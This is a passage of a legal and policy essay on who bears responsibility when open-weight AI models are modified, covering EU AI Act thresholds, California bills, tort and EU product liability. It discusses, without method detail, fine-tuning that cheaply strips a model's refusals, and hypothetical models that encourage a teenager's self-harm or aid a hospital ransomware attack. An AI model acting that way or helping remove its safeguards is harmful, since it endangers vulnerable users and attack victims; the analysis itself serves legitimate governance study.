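A different threshold applies if the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took. For a model without systemic risk, the threshold falls to a third of 10²³, about 3.3 × 10²². The example fine-tuning would still be below it, but one of 5 × 10²² would be above it, even though that is only 5% of the usual threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the substitute threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A modifier can therefore take on duties it would not have had if the developer had disclosed the true figure. The developer can easily prevent this by publishing the number of parameters and training tokens.

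Modifiers who work in succession can also each stay below the threshold. If five companies each added 2.5 × 10²³ operations to the example model, none would cross the threshold on its own, even though the total of 1.25 × 10²⁴ would be more than a third of the compute used in the original training.

The rule applies only to changes made by someone other than the original provider. When the original provider keeps training its own model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model and expects the provider to keep its documentation and risk assessments up to date. On this reading, GLM-5.3 is the same model as GLM-5.2 because they share a base, even though GLM-5.3 is much better at building exploits. If an outside company had achieved the same gain with less than a third of the computation used to train the original model, the indicative test would not have made that company a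 provider.

### A small change that removes safeguards

Suppose someone fine-tunes the example model to stop refusing harmful requests. The House committees estimated that doing this to Zhipu's model would take a few thousand dollars of computing. At $2 per chip-hour, $4,000 buys 2,000 chip-hours, about 0.3% of the amount needed to reach the one-third threshold.

The modifier could arguably still become a provider. Under the guidelines, the amount of computation is only an indication, and the underlying test includes whether the modification significantly changes the model's systemic risk. Removing the refusals from a very capable model could meet that test. But the European Commission's FAQ draws the line more rigidly, stating that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computation. A company below that threshold that had read the FAQ would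 have good reason to think it was not a provider. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The guidelines do suggest that the original provider should deal with the danger from smaller modifications. The European Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change a model's systemic risk. But the provider can foresee the effects of many smaller ones. Developers know that people remove refusals, so the provider of an open-weight model with systemic risk should assess what its model can do without them, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

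The example model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the Act doesn't presume that it has systemic risk. Unless the Commission designates it as having such risk, neither the developer who releases it nor the person who removes its refusals has a duty under the model rules to test for misuse. That may be acceptable if models trained with this much computation can't do much damage. But what a given amount of training can produce changes as methods improve, so the right threshold changes too.

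Williams and colleagues offer a test for modifiers that doesn't depend mainly on computation. It has three questions:

1. Is the original model already subject to regulation?
2. Did the modifier significantly alter its safeguards, intentionally or knowingly?
3. If not, did the modifier have other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk?

A modifier would be covered if the answer was yes to the first question and to either of the others. Reasons for concern could include a warning from the original developer, a large gain in ability on dangerous tasks, or heavy use of computation. Modifiers who were covered would have to register and show either that the change hadn't raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that they had dealt with the risk.

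This test would cover someone who deliberately removes a regulated model's refusals for $4,000, but an anonymous uploader is unlikely to register. It would work better against identifiable companies. It also gives careless companies a reason not to retest a model after changing it, because they can then say they didn't know its refusals had weakened, unless the releasing developer had warned them.

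Hacker and Holweg would keep a computation threshold and add a check for new or increased risks. One of their examples is a model that generates a false criminal accusation against a law professor because its fine-tuning data included several news reports of similar accusations at the same institution. A small amount of fine-tuning could cause that, and testing the original model would not reveal it. They want the original developer to test the base model on standard benchmarks and the modifier to test the adapted model in its intended setting. If something goes wrong, investigators can run the same prompt on both versions to see whether the modification caused the fault. Open weights help because the original remains available as long as others have copies, even if the developer withdraws it.

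The drawback is that modifiers would have to use judgement to assess risk, whereas they can calculate how much computation they used. Thousands of companies would have to make at least a brief assessment to find out whether the law applied to them, and some would reach the conclusion that suited them. Hacker and Holweg suggest simpler compliance for small firms. They would also use the same line to decide who counts as a manufacturer when someone seeks compensation for harm.

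One new EU prohibition applies regardless of the amount of computation used. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the AI Act has prohibited two more practices since 2 December 2026. The changes concern AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, according to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). A provider may not supply a system intended for this, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. Anyone who uses a system for this purpose also breaks the law, however little they changed the model.

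The safeguards must account for foreseeable ways of getting around them that need no "significant technical modification". Courts may have to decide whether running a ready-made program that strips out refusals counts as a significant modification. If people get around the safeguards, the provider has to take reasonable corrective measures, and what is reasonable depends partly on whether it released the system openly. The ban applies to systems, so its effect on a developer that publishes only weights is less clear.

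### How the EU enforces these rules

The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3, have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or order its recall, though a recall can't retrieve copies of open weights that people already have.

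Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some concerned safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content, a requirement that also applies to open-source developers. In December, Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over break-ins by their models, possibly before the end of the month. The Commission said it had so far sent only requests for information. Nothing reported about these cases depends on the one-third rule, so modifiers still have little guidance beyond the guidelines.

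Companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office if its provider breaks the rules. This could help a bank that gets no useful documentation for a model with systemic risk. If the model is open-source and doesn't pose systemic risk, the bank can't complain about missing documentation, because the developer didn't have to provide it.

### California's two bills

California considered a much stricter rule for developers who release models. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the models from causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

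This duty extended to derivatives, including unmodified copies and cheaply fine-tuned versions. A fine-tuned version became a new model with its own responsible developer only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. For a model that had just passed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, that was 30% of the original training compute, close to the one-third threshold in the EU. But because the amount was fixed, it would have been 3% for a model trained with ten times as much compute.

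The two rules differ much more for changes below the threshold. If someone had spent $4,000 to remove a covered model's refusals, SB 1047 would still have required the original developer to have taken reasonable care against that possibility. It wouldn't have made the developer automatically liable for everything a modifier did, and the duty to be able to shut a model down would have applied only to copies the developer controlled.

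*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* objects that broad duties of this kind favour closed models, since the developer of an open-weight model can't see or control how people use it. This is a strong objection to making developers monitor copies, but a weaker one to making them consider, before they publish, the cheap and predictable changes others could make. Still, a developer that found a serious danger might have been able to take reasonable care only by withholding the weights, which supporters of open models understandably saw as a possible ban.

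Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but relies mainly on disclosure. Developers of these "frontier" models must publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified one, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Making a model available for others to modify or copy counts as deploying it, so developers who publish a model's weights still have to publish the report.

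SB 53 has no separate category for derivatives. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations applies to the total from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds another 2 × 10²⁵ has therefore passed the threshold.

The result is probably different if another company adds the last 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The finished model is the same and the combined total still passes the threshold, but the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computation on the model. The second company has used only a fifth of that amount, so it seems neither company would be a frontier developer.

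| Rule | When a modifier takes on duties for the model | Who has to deal with a cheap change that removes refusals |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Usually above one third of the original computation | Original provider, if the model has systemic risk |
| Proposal by Williams and colleagues | When it knowingly alters a regulated model's safeguards, or has other reason to expect unacceptable risk | Modifier, with the original developer expected to plan for it |
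| SB 1047, vetoed | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations and over $10 million | Original developer |
| SB 53, in force | Apparently when its own computation passes 10²⁶ | Nobody expressly, though a large developer's risk framework may cover it |

### China's guidance and the dispute over American reviews

The 2025 version of the Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework warned that defects in an open model can pass to models built on it, and that open release makes malicious models easier to train. A third version followed in September 2026. The framework is guidance, so it doesn't by itself make a Chinese laboratory liable to a fine for what a modifier does.

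The US government has introduced a voluntary safety review for advanced models but published few details about it. MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review apparently leaves out open-weight models. He attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, an industry group, against proposed restrictions on Chinese models. He agrees that a general ban on open-weight models would be a terrible idea, but he wants the review to cover them.

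Reviewers can test an open-weight model with its refusals already removed. This helps answer the common objection that testing the model's safeguards is pointless because people can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy replies instead that fine-tuning can remove a closed model's safeguards too. That is true, but it is a weaker reply because the provider of a hosted model can inspect the training data and close the customer's account.

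It is harder to say what should happen when a model fails. The journalist Tony Peng argues, much as Amodei does about Chinese models, that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy thinks Peng underestimates the law, because the government could order hosting sites and cloud companies to stop offering the model, and most ordinary businesses would then avoid it. Skilled criminals could still get a copy, so a ban would do more to reduce casual misuse than to stop a determined attacker.

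American law also has little power over a Chinese laboratory that publishes weights from China. MacCarthy would require all models, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to pass the same safety checks before entering the American market. He hopes this would give the United States more leverage in safety talks with China. CAISI already tests Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but its published assessments don't oblige developers to change their plans.

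A compulsory review would need a rule for when a modified model must be reviewed again. Otherwise, a company could take a model that had passed, train it to be much better at hacking and release it under a new name without another review. But if every modification needed a new review, Airbnb would have to wait for federal testers each time it updated its pricing filter.

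## Whether giving up control ends responsibility

Regulations such as the EU's AI Act determine who has to test and document a model before anything goes wrong. If someone is harmed, a court may have to decide who pays. The obvious defence for the developer of an open-weight model is that it had no control over the copy that caused the harm. The strength of that defence depends on why control matters to responsibility.

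### Buytaert's principle

Dries Buytaert argued on dri.es in July 2026 that responsibility for harm should fall on the people who controlled the choices that led to it. Open weights spread those choices over several organisations, so Buytaert holds developers responsible for training, testing and the decision to release; hosting sites for showing where a model came from and for the integrity of its files; product builders for permissions and deployment; and users for deliberate misuse.

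His analogy is open-source software. Anyone can use Drupal to run a fraudulent website, and the site's owner is responsible for the fraud, not Drupal's developers. But the developers do control how they handle privately reported security flaws. Drupal's security team keeps a report quiet until it has a fix. If the team announced a flaw months before fixing it, it would deserve some of the blame for the break-ins that followed.

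The principle is attractive partly because it is fair, since people don't usually deserve blame for what they couldn't have changed. It is also practical, because fining a developer for failing to monitor copies on strangers' laptops wouldn't make anyone safer.

### Losing control by choice

But the developer had complete control of the model until it published the weights. It chose to give that control up, knew it couldn't get it back, and could foresee at least some of the results. Similarly, a farmer who opens a gate and lets a bull wander onto a road has no control over the bull when a car hits it, but he is still at fault for opening the gate.

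One of Buytaert's own examples supports this objection. He notes that in many American states, a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later causes harm. The bar doesn't control the customer's car, but it is responsible because it could see what was likely to happen while it could still refuse to serve the customer. Buytaert also accepts that the release of a very dangerous model could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control over it. Under his principle, then, a developer can still be responsible after giving up control, depending on what it knew and did when it released the model. The claim that responsibility ends at release oversimplifies his principle.

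The objection has limits too. Drupal's developers can foresee that somebody will use their code for fraud, but it would be absurd to hold them responsible for every fraudulent site. The bar differs from Drupal in how likely and how serious the harm is, how much the earlier choice adds to it, and what people would lose if the choice had gone the other way. A customer who is refused one more drink loses very little, whereas people would lose a great deal if free web software were withheld. A model developer weighs the same considerations when deciding whether to release one. It is therefore responsible for the foreseeable results of an unreasonable release, but not for every bad result of a reasonable one.

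*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes a broader formula, which would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. It mainly concerns regulated businesses that use AI. They would keep primary responsibility, but they may not know about a risk because a supplier keeps it confidential or hasn't noticed it, or because it arises only when several components work together. By these criteria, the developer of an open-weight model has little control after release, but it has made a large contribution and often knows more about the model than anyone else.

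### How engineers pass responsibility along

Dividing responsibility among many people works only if each of them accepts a share. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they tended to think preventing that harm was the job of someone earlier or later in the supply chain.

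An academic who had found a better way to optimise models said his only worry about it was the general ways people can abuse machine learning. Work at this early stage of the supply chain was compared to making machinery for a customer who produces pipe that becomes the barrel of a gun. Later in the chain, an engineer had built translation demos from ready-made components and published them. He didn't take full responsibility for the framework he had used, and he expected the next engineer to know that translations can be biased. He thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service.

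The technical lead of a company making virtual-reality software for defence clients was relieved that programme managers stood between him and the users. But he knew that his company had to choose its customers carefully, and he worried about depending on a Facebook platform he didn't trust. The engineers generally believed that a system's effects are easier to control when it has a narrower range of uses.

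Widder and Nafus thought the translation engineer's remarks sounded like statements of fact rather than excuses. They trace this attitude largely to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that someone can work on one without knowing the details of the others. Modularity makes large projects manageable, but people who work this way also learn to ignore whatever lies outside their own part. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they compare this attitude to that of Nike, which at first denied responsibility for sweatshop conditions in the making of its shoes because it had outsourced the work to a subcontractor.

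The interviews show how some engineers think, but they don't measure how often that attitude leads to harm. The researchers interviewed a small group, all but one of them men, and found some participants through existing contacts. But *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a similar problem from the point of view of people seeking redress. When many organisations contribute to a system and few keep good records, each can plausibly blame another, which creates a "nobody's fault" environment.

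Buytaert's principle could make this worse if companies use it as the engineers did, to list what they don't control. Widder and Nafus prefer what the anthropologist Lucy Suchman calls located accountability, in which people act on what they can see from their own position and build working relationships with others in the chain. They don't want every engineer to have to foresee every possible use. Under this approach, a developer that releases a model could ask companies that fine-tune it what went wrong and share the answers with other companies.

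### What an injured person has to prove

Tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongful harm, is a good test of whether giving up control ends responsibility, because courts have long dealt with people who set something dangerous in motion and then lost control of it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains how American tort law would apply to AI developers. The usual claim is for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

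The injured person first has to show that the developer owed them a duty. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. This duty doesn't depend on a contract, so it can protect people who have never heard of the model. However, it covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances.

The next requirement is breach, meaning that the developer was careless. Courts give weight to safety regulations and industry practice, so a developer that skips a test most of its competitors run is in a weak position.

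Causation is often the hardest part to establish. The developer's carelessness must have caused the harm; it isn't enough that the developer was careless and the model was involved. If a developer failed to run a safety test that would have found nothing, the failure caused no harm.

A developer may still be liable when a criminal misuses its model. Courts now tend to treat such misuse as an intervening cause, which ends the developer's liability, only if the developer couldn't have foreseen it. AI companies have publicly warned about misuse for years, so they will find it hard to argue that it was unforeseeable. But van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a pliable concept. Some courts have protected gun makers from claims over foreseeable shootings because they thought such liability would be bad policy. Tort law also differs from state to state.

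*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives two examples of how far courts can differ. Florida's highest court recognised that an organisation holding anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. Other courts have ruled that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers hold driving licences. An open-weight model that drafts emails is more like the car, and one that could help a novice make a pathogen would be more like the anthrax. The organisation lost control of the anthrax through theft, so a developer that gives away something comparably dangerous can hardly deserve more protection from liability.

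### Product liability and free releases

Product liability is a separate set of rules for defective products. Parts of it are strict, meaning the manufacturer may have to pay even if it was careful. American courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Google and the makers of the Character.AI chatbot app after her son's suicide. Ramakrishnan calls it the first major tort suit over chatbots of this kind. In 2025, a federal trial court in Florida decided that the app counted as a product, and let her pursue the claim that Google had supplied a component of it and helped to build that component in. These were preliminary rulings, in which a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account of the facts is true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was responsible. Google's alleged involvement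 also went well beyond publishing a file for strangers to download, so the case offers weak guidance on open-weight developers.

Even if a model is a product, American product liability covers only products sold or distributed commercially. In Ramakrishnan's example, a teenager downloads an open-weight model that induces them to self-harm because the developer failed to test it properly. Product liability arguably applies if the developer published the model for commercial advantage, such as to increase demand for something else it sells, but almost certainly doesn't if it had no commercial motive. A negligence claim is available either way, unless a court makes an exception for policy reasons.

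Courts could extend product liability to all free releases, but Ramakrishnan warns that a hobbyist who put a free model into a free app could then be liable for the developer's mistake, because these rules cover everyone who distributes a product.

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that donating a model to the public doesn't remove the ordinary reasons for requiring care. Doctors at a free clinic, similarly, still have to take care with their patients. Some people assume that open-source developers are immune from all liability, an idea Choi traces to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from claims by people they had injured.

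Open-source programmers have rarely had to pay damages. Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, attributes this to a strong tradition of forbearance, backed by licence terms, and to the difficulty of enforcing the law against unpaid, scattered and often anonymous contributors. Companies like Meta and Alibaba, by contrast, are easy to identify and have the money to pay.

A better argument against liability is that nobody knows what reasonable care means for an open-weight model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that the available standards and customs come mainly from developers of closed models, and that the uncertainty discourages the release of capable open models. Courts can avoid holding developers to customs they can't follow, such as monitoring users, by asking what a careful developer would do before publishing weights and by counting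 the benefits of release. Developers would still be unsure of the result until courts had decided a few cases.

### Strict liability and the problem of proof

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants AI developers to be strictly liable, partly because it is hard to prove that a developer's carelessness caused an injury. An injured person may be able to show that a developer skipped a test but not that the test would have prevented the injury, because nobody can trace the fault through the model's inner workings. Under strict liability, the injured person would only have to show that the model caused the harm.

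Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax the rules on causation when proof is unusually difficult and the defendant was clearly careless. His larger objection is that strict liability would make developers pay for harm that no sensible person would blame on them. If a model taught programming so well that a beginner learned enough to break into someone's crypto wallet, a fully strict rule would make the developer pay for the theft. Since developers receive only part of the benefit of good teaching, they might make the model teach less. Weil proposes subsidising useful AI development. But a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's incentive to block each answer that might lead to a claim, and a subsidy for each useful answer would be almost impossible to run.

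A narrower rule could apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. This avoids the problem of the programming teacher, but courts have generally applied such rules to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell or distribute them. In the Axios article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts regard AI as socially useful.

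Under either rule, open weights also make it harder to trace a cyberattack to a particular model. The provider of a hosted model may have logs showing who used it, but if the attacker ran a downloaded model, the victim may never find out which one. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse reason to release the weights, which is the riskier choice.

To illustrate the incentive, suppose an attack would cost its victims €10 million, and a model is three times as likely to contribute to one if the developer publishes the weights.

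| | Hosted release | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of contributing to an attack | 1% | 3% |
| Expected harm | €100,000 | €300,000 |
| Chance that victims can prove which model was involved | 60% | 10% |
| Expected payment under strict liability | €60,000 | €30,000 |
| Expected payment under negligence, if only the open release was careless | €0 | €30,000 |

Under strict liability, choosing the open release would halve the developer's expected payments, even though it triples the expected harm. Under negligence, the developer would pay nothing for the careful hosted release, which gives it a reason to choose that one. But the €30,000 it would expect to pay for the open release is only a tenth of the expected harm, so a developer that stood to gain more than €30,000 from openness might still go ahead. Better tracing of models would help, because every increase in the 10% brings the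 developer's costs closer to the harm it causes.

Ramakrishnan would let juries infer negligence from a model's behaviour alone when it clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide. This would work well for a developer's own chatbot. If someone else has fine-tuned the model, though, its behaviour may reflect that person's care more than the original developer's. The proposal also does little for victims of a criminal whose model worked as he intended.

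Liability can also discourage testing. A developer that measures how well a modified version of its model can write exploits creates evidence that it foresaw an attack, and a jury might award extra damages because the developer released the model anyway. Developers that test more carefully would then create more evidence against themselves. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability can't replace regulation that makes developers investigate risks, even ones they would rather not know about.

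### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It came into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products that reach the EU market after that deadline, and a 1985 directive still covers older ones.

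The new rules treat software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people run it on their own devices or use it over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court will presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence or the product obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

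Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't purely for business, or loss of data that they don't use professionally. A company that loses money in a cyberattack can't use these rules, nor can someone whose only complaint is that a chatbot revealed their address.

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Uploading such software to a public repository doesn't by itself count as putting it on the market. The supply becomes commercial if the supplier charges for the software, or asks for personal data and uses it for more than improving the software's security or compatibility.

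A university that publishes a small research model is probably exempt, but a large company may not be. Supplying a product for free can still be commercial, as in a sponsorship campaign, and giving away weights to attract customers to a paid hosting service looks similar. The developer might also fail to qualify because the directive describes open-source software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use and change it. But the directive doesn't mention model weights, and it excludes mere information and source code from the definition of a product, so a developer could argue that a bare file of weights isn't a product.

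A company that puts a free model into a commercial product can't rely on the exemption for free software. If the model is defective, an injured person can claim from that company but not from the volunteer who developed the model. If the developer released the defective model commercially, the developer and the company may each be liable for the full amount, and whichever pays can try to recover some of it from the other. A disclaimer in the licence doesn't affect the injured person's claim.

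Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then markets it or puts it into service, becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. Where product safety law sets no threshold for a substantial modification, the change must affect the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. The amount of computation is irrelevant, so fine-tuning far below the AI Act's one-third threshold could qualify.

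Modifiers can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part they didn't affect. This is easier for a mechanic who has replaced a car's brakes than for a company whose fine-tuning has adjusted every weight in a model.

The directive also defines control more broadly than most people would. A manufacturer controls a modification if it makes the change itself or if it "authorises or consents to" someone else's. A licence such as Apache 2.0 authorises anyone to modify the model. Read literally, the directive therefore gives a commercial developer legal control over changes it will never see, and the developer can't defend itself by showing that the defect arose after release.

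Courts may well reject that literal reading. The directive's example of consent is a manufacturer that lets a particular company supply updates for its smart appliance, which is much more specific than permission given to everyone. A manufacturer also doesn't consent to an added component merely by making the addition technically possible or failing to forbid it. But if courts adopted the literal reading, the developer would remain liable because of its permissive licence, even though that licence ended its practical control.

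### A model fine-tuned for teenagers

Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on thousands of friendly conversations. It sells the result in Europe in 2027 as a study companion for 13- to 17-year-olds. The original model urged users who mentioned self-harm to get help, but the fine-tuned version tends to agree with whatever they say. The start-up checks that the app is good at maths but doesn't repeat any safety tests. A distressed 15-year-old confides in the app, which encourages her to hurt herself, and she does.

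The start-up bears most of the responsibility. It chose the audience, changed the weights and sold the product. Researchers had known since 2023 that harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, so failing to retest an app for children was careless. An expert could test causation by running the girl's messages through both the original model and the fine-tuned one. If only the fine-tuned model encourages her, and does so repeatedly, a basic safety test would probably have caught the fault.

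The start-up might say it was only using someone else's model. Zhang (2026) rejects this argument in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* because fine-tuning can change what a model does and how risky it is. Zhang would base liability on the fine-tuner's control over those changes and judge foreseeability objectively, so the start-up couldn't avoid liability by saying it hadn't heard of the problem. The start-up would also have to disclose risks and keep records, which would help the girl's lawyers compare the two versions of the model.

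Under the European Union's directive, the start-up is a manufacturer because it sells the app under its own name. A court would consider the needs of the teenagers the app was meant for and how children can be expected to behave. A warning on the sign-up page wouldn't make a defective app safe.

The developer that released the model would have a good defence if it had warned that fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour and published a test to run afterwards. Ramakrishnan discusses a similar case, in which a university carelessly fine-tunes a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. He doubts that any court would make the developer pay unless the developer had reason to expect the university to be careless.

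If the original model also encouraged self-harm, the developer would share responsibility, because the start-up would have missed and passed on a fault that was already there. Even for a fault that arose after release, the developer might be negligent if it had kept quiet about tests showing that a little fine-tuning removed the safe behaviour.

The site that distributed the original model did little wrong, since it offered a general-purpose model that behaved safely. A host that ran the fine-tuned version would be more responsible if it had ignored complaints. A court can reduce compensation when an injured person was at fault, but the girl's conduct should hardly count against her, because the start-up sold the app to teenagers and should have expected some of them to trust it.

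The claimant may be fully compensated only if the developer is also liable. Suppose a court awards her €500,000 but the start-up has only €50,000. If the developer is liable under the directive, she can recover the remaining €450,000 from the developer, even if the start-up was much more to blame. Otherwise, she may never receive that money.

### A criminal with a copy stripped of safeguards

Suppose a developer releases a model that is very good at finding and exploiting security flaws but trains it to refuse requests for attacks. An anonymous person removes the refusals and uploads the result. A criminal downloads it, uses it to break into a hospital's network and demands a ransom. While the hospital can't open its records, a patient gets the wrong drug and suffers lasting injury.

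The criminal is most to blame, but the police may never find him, and he may have no money if they do. The patient therefore has reason to look at everyone else who contributed to the harm.

The person who removed the refusals meant to make a model that would help with attacks, though perhaps for security research. Sharing it with a few vetted colleagues would have been reasonable. Offering it to everyone is harder to defend, but a court could not consider the question until the patient identified the uploader.

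The hosting site could have put the modified model behind a registration page or taken it down. The case against the site would be stronger if someone had reported that criminals were using that copy. The hospital may also have been careless if it ignored a security patch or had no paper backup for prescriptions, and, unlike the uploader, it is easy to find.

The patient's lawyers need to show that the releasing developer did something careless that made a difference. Pointing to the model's weak refusals wouldn't be enough, because stronger ones would probably have only delayed the uploader. A stricter licence or a better model card wouldn't have stopped the criminal either. The lawyers' most promising claim is that the developer should not have published a model with this ability, or should have given defenders more time first. A court would then have to consider what the developer had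 learned from testing the model without refusals, and whether the benefits of release justified the danger.

Even if the release was careless, the developer can argue that the criminal would have used another model. That argument is weak if no other available model was as capable, so the first developer to release a model with a dangerous ability faces more legal risk than those that follow.

A court might make it easier for the patient to prove causation. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 negligence ruling by Judge Guido Calabresi. Under that ruling, if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, this can be enough for a jury to find that the act caused it. A cyberattack after a reckless release could fit that description. The patient would still have to show which model the criminal used, perhaps from files on a computer the police had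 seized.

The EU directive may help the patient more against companies other than the model's developer. A manufacturer's liability for a defective product doesn't shrink when a criminal exploits the defect. If the hospital's software had a security hole that made it defective, the software's maker couldn't avoid paying by blaming the attacker. The model's developer could argue that its model refused harmful requests when it was released and that a stranger created the defect later. The patient could answer that the public is entitled to expect safeguards that a stranger can't easily remove. But no developer has shown that it can build such safeguards into an open-weight model, so a court that accepted the patient's argument would come close to declaring every highly capable open-weight model defective.

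Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that tort law is also limited by what a company can pay, which matters most for the worst attacks. If the same model helped criminals shut down hundreds of hospitals, the damages could far exceed the developer's assets. Harm beyond that point would cost the developer nothing more, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it no additional reason to be careful before release.
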